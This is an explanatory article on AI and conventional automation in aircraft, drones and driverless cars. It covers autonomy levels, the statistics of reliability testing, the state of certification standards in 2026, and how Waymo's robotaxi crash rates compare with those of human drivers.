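# What AI systems can do in operating aircraft, spacecraft and other crewed or safety-critical systems without human control

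## What it means for an AI system to operate a vehicle

Vehicle automation is the use of software to do work that a pilot, driver or train operator would otherwise do. It is older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. Automatic landings date back to the mid-1960s, according to the aircraft maker Embraer, cited by FlightGlobal. Robotaxis now carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

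The software in these machines varies widely. Engineers wrote the rules of the older systems by hand, while many newer systems learned their behaviour from data or simulated practice. Since about 2023, researchers have also tried using language models, the programs behind chatbots, to interpret a person's instructions to a drone. News reports tend to call all of these systems "autonomous". The standard vocabulary for automated road vehicles, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), avoids the word, partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help, such as advice from a human when it gets stuck.

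### The parts of the operator's job

SAE International divides driving into six continuous subtasks: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable to others with lights, horn and signals. The list excludes choosing a destination and handling a breakdown. SAE treats handling a breakdown as a separate function because a system that can drive may be unable to deal with its own failures.

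The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) divides a pilot's work a little differently. Its *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guidance document for airlines, covers how pilots plan, carry out and check an aircraft's path and energy (its height and speed, which a pilot can trade for each other). Its topics include flying by hand, managing automated systems and monitoring the flight.

Operating a vehicle, whether a car or a spacecraft, involves sensing, steering and controlling speed, navigating, communicating, handling failures and deciding when to stop. The last of these is easy to overlook, and includes deciding not to set out, to turn back, or to break off a landing a few seconds before touchdown.

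An ordinary airline flight shows how far each part of operating a vehicle has been automated. Before departure, the two pilots check the weather, the fuel and the state of the aircraft. They enter the route into the flight management system, a computer that the FAA described in 1997 as being used for flight planning, navigation, performance management, guidance and progress monitoring. They ask by radio for permission to move and taxi to the runway by hand, and one of them then flies the take-off by hand. Embraer has built a system that would raise the nose automatically at the right moment during take-off, with the crew still supervising and ready to intervene. AVweb's *Embraer Automatic Takeoff System Nears Certification* reported in August 2026 that the system was close to approval.

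The crew may engage the autopilot above a set minimum height. The autopilot then steers and holds the selected height, an automatic throttle holds the speed, and the flight management system supplies the route. This can go on for hours. When an air traffic controller calls with a new height, the pilots repeat the instruction aloud so that both sides can check it (the read-back), then dial the number into the autopilot, which has no access to the conversation. If the radar shows a thunderstorm ahead, the pilots choose a way round it and ask for permission to take it.

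Suppose an engine begins to lose oil pressure. The aircraft's computers display a warning and perhaps a checklist. The crew must work out whether the gauge or the engine is at fault, whether to shut the engine down, and which airport to fly to. If the autopilot also stops working, a pilot has to fly by hand. The US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) believes this is why the FAA is concerned that automation may erode pilots' manual flying skills. The aircraft may well land itself if both it and the runway have the right equipment, but the pilots set up the approach, monitor it, and decide whether to continue.

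The autopilot does most of the flying when measured in hours, but a much smaller share of the whole job. It steers and does much of the navigation, while the crew communicates, handles most failures and makes nearly every decision to stop.

### Three technologies

Conventional automation is control software whose rules engineers wrote in advance. An autopilot that holds a height, for example, converts the gap between the actual and selected heights into a command. A simple rule might command 5 feet per minute of climb for every foot the aircraft is too low, up to a limit of 1,000 feet per minute. The commanded climb would be 500 feet per minute at 100 feet below the selected height and 100 feet per minute at 20 feet below, so the aircraft levels off gently. Flight computers repeat such calculations many times a second. Engineers can read the rule, work out its behaviour on paper and test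 it at its limits.

Rule-based flight software fails mostly by following its rules exactly in situations where they are wrong. A faulty sensor can cause this, and so can being in the wrong mode. A mode is one of several sets of rules the crew can switch between. For example, a dial reading of 33 might command a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees in one mode, which is about 800 feet per minute at a normal approach speed, and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute in another. The software works perfectly in both cases. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, therefore puts little weight on whether pilots call out a mode's name. It wants them to understand the mode's consequences and anticipate which mode comes next.

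A learned controller also turns measurements into commands, but its rule for doing so comes from training rather than from a programmer. The rule is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with many adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers using either recordings of good operation or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. After training, each command takes a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a modest-sized network can issue commands as often as a conventional autopilot.

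It is hard to predict what an AI system will do when it operates a vehicle. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) lists the ways in which such systems differ from ordinary software. Their performance depends heavily on data, written requirements may not fully describe their behaviour, and they may be sensitive to a change in operating context, poor data or a model update. A network that has practised landings in a thousand simulated crosswinds may handle the next one well but respond oddly to wet snow on a sensor, and an inspector could not have found the problem beforehand by reading the code. European guidance is still changing. EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning to its concept paper on AI only in June 2026, in a draft released for comment.

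Language models are also learned systems. Developers train them on text, and often on images and sound. The models produce text piece by piece, and other software can treat that text as a command. They are attractive because they accept ordinary language, but their slow responses are an obstacle to using them for steering. An airliner on approach at 140 knots covers about 72 metres a second, so it travels about 140 metres in the two seconds a reply might take. That delay hardly matters when choosing an alternative airport.

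Engineers therefore tend to use the language model for high-level planning and leave the work that must be done quickly to other systems. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone system built this way. A pilot types a mission into a chat window, such as a delivery to a supermarket. The language model extracts the kinds of place involved and the pilot's constraints, and a map service supplies coordinates. Conventional algorithms then put the stops in order, plan a path around restricted airspace and bad weather, and add the take-off and landing patterns. The drone's own flight controller follows this plan while a person on the ground watches and can take over. A mistake by the language model still affects the later steps, so if it misidentifies the destination, the algorithms will plan a route to the wrong place.

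Yuan and colleagues outline a five-step scale for the language model's role: parsing instructions, planning routes, planning paths, coordinating the control system and acting as the autopilot. They put their own system on the first step and judged the models of 2025 still too limited for safety-critical drone operations. Models have improved quickly since, so that judgement is better read as applying only to the models of that time. The division of labour between language model and flight controller is likely to last longer. With this division, a successful flight by a drone said to have an "AI pilot" is evidence about its flight controller at least as much as about its language model.

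### Who is in charge

A person usually supervises a vehicle described as "autonomous," but the term does not specify who. On an airliner, the crew operates the automation and is responsible for the flight. A test aircraft may carry a qualified safety pilot who does not fly but can take over at any moment. Other vehicles have a remote supervisor who monitors them and can advise or command them. Some vehicles have no real-time supervision, although a company still maintains and dispatches them.

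SAE International distinguishes remote driving, in which a distant person brakes and steers, from remote assistance, in which the person only supplies information or advice. In one of its examples, a driverless car stops before an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed. The car does all the driving, but it would have stayed stopped without the human. Remote assistance has become a regular occupation. In August 2026, AVSC, an industry consortium for automated vehicles, published a common baseline for training, qualifying and assessing remote assistants (AVSC 2026).

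An intervention is any moment when a human takes control from the system or corrects it. An accident-free trial with forty interventions is a different result from one with none. EASA warns that having a human "in the loop" is not enough unless the role is workable, with training, suitable alerts and a means of recovery.

### Levels, operating conditions and fallback

Two scales are in common use, one for AI in aviation and one for driving. They share numbers and little else.

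| Level | EASA: AI in aviation | SAE International: road vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | The driver does all the driving |
| 1 | AI helps a person to take in information or decide | The system steers or controls speed, but not both at once |
| 2 | AI decides or acts automatically under human oversight | The system does both; the driver watches the road and supervises |
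| 3 | AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time | The system does all the driving in set conditions; a person must take over on request |
| 4 | (no such level) | As 3, but the system also copes with its own failures |
| 5 | (no such level) | As 4, wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

Level 3 on the road requires a qualified person to be ready to take over, but EASA explains that at Level 3 in aviation, that person may be far away or absent.

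An SAE level from 1 to 4 applies only within a system's stated "operational design domain", meaning the weather, places, traffic and equipment states for which engineers designed it. This domain can be very narrow, as in SAE International's example of a vehicle confined to one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. SAE also notes that airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) puts Waymo's robotaxis, which drive among cyclists and delivery vans, at the same level. The level alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard the driving is.

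Manufacturers assign the level themselves, based on what they designed the feature to do, so it does not measure skill either. SAE International concedes that no set of tests could conclusively verify the level. A prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver on board is correcting it.

SAE's Levels 3 and 4 differ in their fallback, the response when something breaks or the vehicle is about to leave its operating conditions. A Level 3 car asks its user to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. A Level 4 car must unaided reach a stable, stopped state, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition, for example by switching on its hazard lights, pulling on to the shoulder and summoning help. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air. Its fallback is to keep flying, perhaps with damaged controls, until it reaches a surface on which it can land, so the hardest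 part of the job may come when the equipment is at its worst.

### Three abilities

The first ability is to carry out operational tasks, such as taking off, keeping a lane, docking, or bringing a damaged machine to a safe stop. A fair description of a success includes the operating conditions and how many times a human intervened.

Understanding and following spoken instructions is a separate skill from flying the aircraft. A system has to recognize the words despite static and accents, identify the action and the number, determine that the call was meant for its aircraft and not one with a similar call sign, read the instruction back, and carry it out. An error at any step can put even a well-flown aircraft at the wrong altitude.

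The third ability is refusing a command that would endanger people, whether the command is mistaken or malicious. Some refusals need no understanding, because engineers can set a fixed limit on speed or angle and have software enforce it. Others depend on the situation. An order to descend to 3,000 feet is routine over the sea but fatal in cloud over a 5,000-foot mountain. Refusing too readily is also dangerous, because the right order in an emergency may look reckless. Under SAE International's road standard, Level 1 and 2 systems disengage as soon as the driver asks, but a Level 4 system may delay.

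### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can calculate how much failure-free operation is needed to support a claim about rare accidents, and the amount is often discouragingly large. Service records show what happened to real passengers, but only in the places and weather the operator chose, and with whatever remote help it provided. Supervised trials test a real machine under real risk, but when the safety pilot intervenes, nobody can be sure how the flight would have ended otherwise. Simulators allow tests that no one would try with people aboard, such as engine fires and malicious orders, but the results are only as reliable as the simulator is realistic. An accident report reconstructs a single failure in detail but does not show how often such failures happen. Studies of human crews provide the standard of comparison, and they include the small problems that pilots correct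 before anyone else notices, which are missing from accident statistics.

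## How much testing it takes to show that a system is reliable

Ten safe landings in a row don't show that a system is reliable, because one that crashes on one landing in five, on average, still has about an 11% chance of achieving them. Public demonstrations are weaker evidence still, because the developer picks the day, place and weather, and need not publish failed attempts. Fatal failures must be extremely rare in a system that carries passengers, and it takes an enormous amount of operation to show that they are extremely rare rather than just uncommon.

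### The rule of three

Suppose that a system has the same unknown chance p of failing on every trial, and that one trial has no effect on the next. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 100, and after 3,000 it is about 1 in 1,000.

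The 3/n figure is an upper bound, and the true failure rate may be far lower, but a record without failures cannot show that by itself. The approximation is rough for very short records (the exact bound after ten trials is 26%, not 30%). After one success the exact bound is 95%, so the first real emergency landing by Garmin's Autoland, a system that lands a light aircraft when its pilot cannot, could by itself establish only that the failure rate was no higher than 95%. A single failure during the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

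### A billion flight hours

The usual target for the most critical systems on an airliner is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, put the historical requirement at a failure probability of between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, for flights of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the one-in-a-billion target takes 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need 82 years to fly that many hours.

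Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, made the same point with a requirement ten times stricter: one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or 10 billion hours. They calculated that a tester running ten copies of the system day and night, about as many as they thought a budget would normally allow, would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years.

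Developers fix bugs as they find them, and "reliability growth" models try to predict the final failure rate from the pace of improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second must fail on fewer than about 3 inputs in a million billion. If the trend continued perfectly, the tested program would reach that rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take some 340,000 years of running, because the last bugs so rarely cause failures. The equivalent figures for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

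Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a reliability target low enough to test or stop expecting to measure the reliability of such software by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that science can justify only fairly modest claims about software reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, partly disagreed. He argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that where they can, only following a standard may leave avoidable risk.

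### Deaths per mile

Road deaths are more frequent than airliner catastrophes, so showing that a driverless fleet is safe takes less testing, but still a lot. The U.S. road death rate was 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). The early federal estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, as Fox 32 Chicago reported in *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). At the 2026 rate, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 294 million miles (3 divided by the rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than the average American driver.

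In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

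A fleet with no deaths is the easiest case. If people do die, the tester has to estimate a rate from the number of deaths, and small counts are noisy. The random scatter in a count of x deaths is roughly the square root of x, so estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count. Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers is harder still. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results, all at 95% confidence, with the human rate per 100 million miles at the head of each column.

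| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if it has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

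If a fleet is only 5% safer than human drivers, the distance needed to demonstrate this rises from 11 billion miles to 215 billion. Regulators may therefore identify a mediocre system quickly, while one slightly safer than human drivers could run for decades before anyone could prove that it is safer.

The comparison with "the human driver" is also less reliable than it seems, because human death rates vary by place and over time. Kalra and Paddock used the national average because they were considering a car that could drive anywhere. A robotaxi confined to one sunny city should be compared with human drivers on similar roads in that city. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved, but had barely fallen further by 2025.

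### Counting milder events

Crashes are much more common than deaths, so one answer to the RAND figures is to count crashes instead. Peter Bishop, of the safety consultancy Adelard, proposed this within days of the report appearing, in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. He pointed out that seat belts and airbags will still prevent crashes from becoming fatal, whoever is driving. On his reading of the RAND graph, a million miles would be enough to show a crash rate at least as good as a human's, and 100 cars together could drive that in a year.

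This is a good argument about crashes, but it applies to deaths only if a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human's. At Kalra and Paddock's rates, human drivers have roughly 174 reported crashes for every death. A driverless car could crash half as often but sometimes fail to see an obstacle and hit it without braking, so that one crash in 50 kills someone. Despite having fewer crashes, it would then cause 1.9 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 1.09.

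Human drivers don't report every crash, which also makes comparison difficult. Kalra and Paddock put the true human crash rate at perhaps 382 per 100 million miles, twice the reported figure, so a company that logs every minor crash could look worse than it is. They also described an early comparison using Google's cars, which by 2015 had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode with trained operators ready to take over. The cars had been in 11 crashes, two with injuries and none fatal. The researchers who made the comparison thought the cars might have fewer crashes with only property damage than human drivers, but could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths. Waymo's passenger mileage now allows firmer comparisons for less severe crashes.

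### Simulation

Computers can run many simulated flights at once, faster than real time. If 10,000 copies of a simulator each ran at 100 times normal speed, they would complete 3 billion flight hours in about four months. Kalra and Paddock wrote that simulation, mathematical modelling and staged scenarios should supplement road testing, but they doubted that even all of these together could establish whether self-driving cars were safe before they went on sale.

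When the test hours are simulated, the rule of three bounds only the failure rate in the simulator. Suppose the designers left out some combination of ice and sensor fault that nobody had thought of, and that in real service it occurs once in 10 million hours and always causes a crash. The simulated record would show no failures, however many hours were added, while the real failure rate would be at least 100 times the target. Simulation is much better at finding faults than at proving that none remain, because a single simulated crash may be enough to expose a fault.

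Someone also has to decide whether each simulated answer was right, which Butler and Finelli noted often makes a test slower than real operation. They found that fast testing could work in principle for systems that rarely make a decision. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a first failure falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. A flight-control computer cannot benefit, because it handles ten inputs a second or more. A language model that chooses an alternative airport once a day seems closer to the favourable case, but someone would still have to mark about 400 million test answers.

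### Redundancy

Airliners carry duplicates of critical equipment. If one hydraulic pump fails in 1 in 1,000 flights and a second pump fails as often for unrelated reasons, both fail on only 1 in 1,000,000 flights. Engineers can measure each part's failure rate separately and multiply the rates, which lets them establish very low failure rates without testing for billions of hours.

The equivalent for software is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. Butler and Finelli gave an example with three versions, each of which errs on one input in a million. If their errors are independent, two or more versions will err together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the failure probability is then about 1 in 100 million per hour. If the errors are not independent, it could be as high as 1 in 100 per hour.

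Separate power supplies and wiring make it reasonable to treat failures from hardware wear as independent. Programmers tend to find the same things difficult, so their mistakes may not be independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, recounted by Butler and Finelli, 27 versions of one program were run on a million test inputs. Each version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, but versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, and the experimenters rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers disputed the experiment's credibility, but further experiments confirmed its result.

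If a system's software versions are fairly unreliable, testing can show that they do not fail independently, but it cannot confirm independence at the level of reliability airliners need. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail at the same time about once in 10 billion hours. If the real figure were once in 10 million, a hundred years of testing would still most likely show no simultaneous failure, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

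This doubt applies at least as strongly to learned controllers. Two neural networks trained on the same recordings both lack whatever the recordings left out, even if different teams trained them. A run-time monitor is a more promising backup because it does not have to solve the same problem as the network. It is a simple program that engineers can check separately, and it takes over at set limits.

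### When the future differs from the past

These calculations all assume that future trials will resemble past ones. Three hundred million miles without a failure in dry cities is strong evidence that a car is reliable in those conditions, but says little about its reliability in snow. An aircraft system tested on long runways may behave differently on a short runway with a mountain at the end. The rule of three cannot account for this because n is only the number of trials, whatever the conditions were.

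Most earlier test evidence surely remains relevant after a minor software fix, but engineers have to judge how much. Strict statistics would require restarting the test count at zero after every change, because each new version is a different system, but no developer could work that way. Judging how much evidence still applies is harder for a retrained neural network, because retraining can alter any of its parameters and so change its behaviour in situations the developer never meant to affect.

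### Confidence from before the test

The RAND calculation assumes that nobody knows anything about the car except its mileage. A researcher who had revisited the problem with colleagues objected to this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to the same mailing list. The researcher argued that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, so the sensible question is how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. The researcher conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

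A simplified example shows how heavily the conclusion depends on engineers' confidence before testing. Suppose they are 90% sure that a flight computer has no fatal flaw. If it does have one, the flaw causes a crash every 10 million hours on average. The fleet then flies 10 million hours without a crash. A flawed computer would have about a 37% chance of achieving this record, so by Bayes' rule the probability of a flaw falls from 10% to about 4%. The expected crash rate is now about 4 per billion hours, still above the target of 1 per billion. If the engineers had been 99% sure at the start, the same record would have brought the expected rate down to about 0.4 per billion hours, which meets the target.

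The argument reduces the hours required from 3 billion to ten million, which is far more manageable. But in this example the conclusion depends less on the safe flying than on the initial 99%, and that figure must come from something other than a record of safe flights.

### How written software gets approved

For conventional automation, that initial confidence comes from the way engineers build and check the software. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, assigns each program a level from A to E according to the harm its failure could do. Level A is for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, while Level C is for software whose failure would significantly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload. Higher levels require the developer to produce more evidence and to have more of it checked independently.

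The method relies mainly on tracing requirements to code and tests. Suppose an autopilot must never command a climb faster than 1,000 feet per minute. Engineers record this limit as a requirement, break it into more detailed requirements, and link those to the lines of code that apply the limit and to the tests that try to exceed it. A reviewer can follow the links in either direction to find requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for, which may make the program do something nobody asked for. At Level A, the tests must also exercise every branch and show that each condition in a decision can affect the result by itself.

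None of this produces a measured failure rate, and the standard does not require one. Aviation authorities in effect took the second of Butler and Finelli's two options and stopped expecting an experiment to measure how often the software fails. They rely on disciplined construction and decades of experience with software built this way.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE (a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment), explained that people cannot directly understand the design of a trained network, and that its low-level details, which training produces, do not trace to functional needs. Testing every branch of the code does not help much, because a network that recognises runways in camera pictures typically performs nearly the same multiplications whatever the picture. A handful of tests may therefore exercise all the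 code and reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next picture.

Engineers also can't write a complete requirement for what a runway looks like, the way they can for a climb limit, so training examples partly replace written requirements. EASA therefore wants evidence about how developers chose and labelled the data, whether the data represent the declared operating conditions, and how the model handles cases outside its training set.

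The SAE and EUROCAE committee defines safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds, with an accepted level of error. By the rule of three, a developer who tests a runway detector on a million independent pictures and finds no mistakes can claim an error rate below about 3 in a million pictures. That is a respectable result for a system that advises a pilot, but it falls far short of showing reliability over a billion hours for a system that lands the aircraft alone and checks several pictures a second.

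### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee, formed in 2019, first listed the problems with existing standards, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. It has since been drafting a new standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. A first ballot at SAE, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and the working group's web page, *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026.

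The standard, when published, will not cover a learned controller that flies an airliner by itself. The 2025 draft applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems, but only up to Level C, so developers could not use it where a failure might destroy the aircraft. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and stop learning before they enter service. The committee has left reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a controller by simulated practice, for a second issue. EUROCAE plans a study for mid-2027 of what that would require.

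EASA has gone furthest towards regulation. In November 2025 it published a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), it covers Levels 1 and 2 on EASA's scale, so a person either makes the decisions or oversees the system that does. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would fit this general framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. EASA's account of its work for a conference in September 2026 mentions the first proposal but not a second.

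For Level 3, where nobody may be supervising in real time, the only guidance is a draft that EASA released in June 2026 for ten weeks of comment. Meanwhile, developers can seek approval case by case. EASA's *AI Roadmap 2.0* (2023) mentions certification projects that had already applied its earlier guidance through special conditions, which are requirements an authority writes for one design. It also lists the approval of advanced automation as an open question.

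The FAA has published less. Its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that traditional design assurance cannot establish the safety of such systems, and its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) calls learned systems a new challenge. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, noted that the FAA's roadmap contains no dates, whereas EASA's anticipated fully autonomous airliners around 2050. Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA also expected to issue a policy statement by the end of 2024 telling applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss certification early. The FAA does not appear to have since issued a rule explaining how a learned system could be certified. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 research project,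 still described uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

Developers today have no accepted general method for showing that a learned controller or a language model is safe enough to have sole charge of an airliner. EASA listed large language models and reinforcement learning as emerging technologies on the programme of its September 2026 conference.

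## Driverless cars and trains in passenger service

Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, has published the largest record so far of a learned system carrying passengers with nobody at the controls. Neural networks do much of the recognising of what is on the road and predicting what it will do next. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to Waymo's safety data page. The fleet has about 4,000 cars and makes more than 500,000 paid trips a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

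### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

The crash counts come from publicly available reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required from operators of automated cars since 2021. The mileage is Waymo's own figure.

Waymo's researchers estimate how often human drivers would have crashed using police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where the cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the researchers multiply the human injury rate by about 1.5. They then weight the result by district to match where Waymo drives, so if a third of its driving is downtown, the downtown crash rate gets a third of the weight in the human benchmark.

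The researchers count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash involving two vehicles. The national rates are 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi usually collides with somebody else's car, so comparing the rate of crashed robotaxis with the rate of human crashes would make robotaxis look nearly twice as bad as they are compared with human drivers.

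By this method, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. The 95% figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Because the count is so small, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The count may also be too low, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" when it cannot get the police report in time.

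The advantage varies considerably by type of crash. The table compares Waymo's injury crashes to June 2026, regardless of fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
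| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A robotaxi can avoid running into the car ahead, but it has limited ability to prevent the car behind from hitting it.

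*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, applied the method to a lower mileage, the first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% fewer than the human benchmarks (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and airbag crashes at intersections were 91% fewer (76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also fewer, by a statistically significant margin. None of the eleven crash types showed a significant increase.

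The standard benchmark ignores the time of day. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues corrected for this over 127 million miles in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, using commercial traffic data. Human drivers crash most between midnight and 4 a.m., and Waymo does a larger share of its driving at dangerous hours and in dangerous districts than people do. Human drivers with the same schedule and routes would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average. Compared with this adjusted benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes (77% to 88%) and 90% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury (78% to 100%).

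### What outsiders have checked

All of those studies are by Waymo's own researchers. The most thorough outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and cases where a human was driving. That left 736 crashes across all companies. They read the account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or well-known company name. They thought this was at least possible for 159 of the crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo car with no driver.

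Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same urban areas. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, based on only two crashes. The study is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and its judgements about what people would report are subjective. It also relies on Waymo's mileage figures.

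| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a multiple of the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Hit from behind by another vehicle | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

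If an interval includes 1, the data cannot rule out that Waymo is no better than human drivers. These numbers were not enough to tell whether the cars were safer around cyclists, although Waymo's later and larger count suggests that they are.

The two human benchmarks agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles but differ widely in San Francisco. Without Waymo's correction for unreported injuries, its human injury rate for Phoenix is 1.33 per million miles, the same as the institute's. In Los Angeles, Waymo's rate is 1.69 and the institute's is 1.73. In San Francisco, they are about 4.6 and 1.27. The most likely reason is that the institute averages over the whole urban area, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the crowded streets where its cars mostly drive. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the same record would be only 47% better than the institute's benchmark,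 which makes no allowance for minor injuries that people never report. Waymo's choice is defensible, since a downtown taxi should be compared with downtown drivers, but its San Francisco percentage is much less certain than its Phoenix one.

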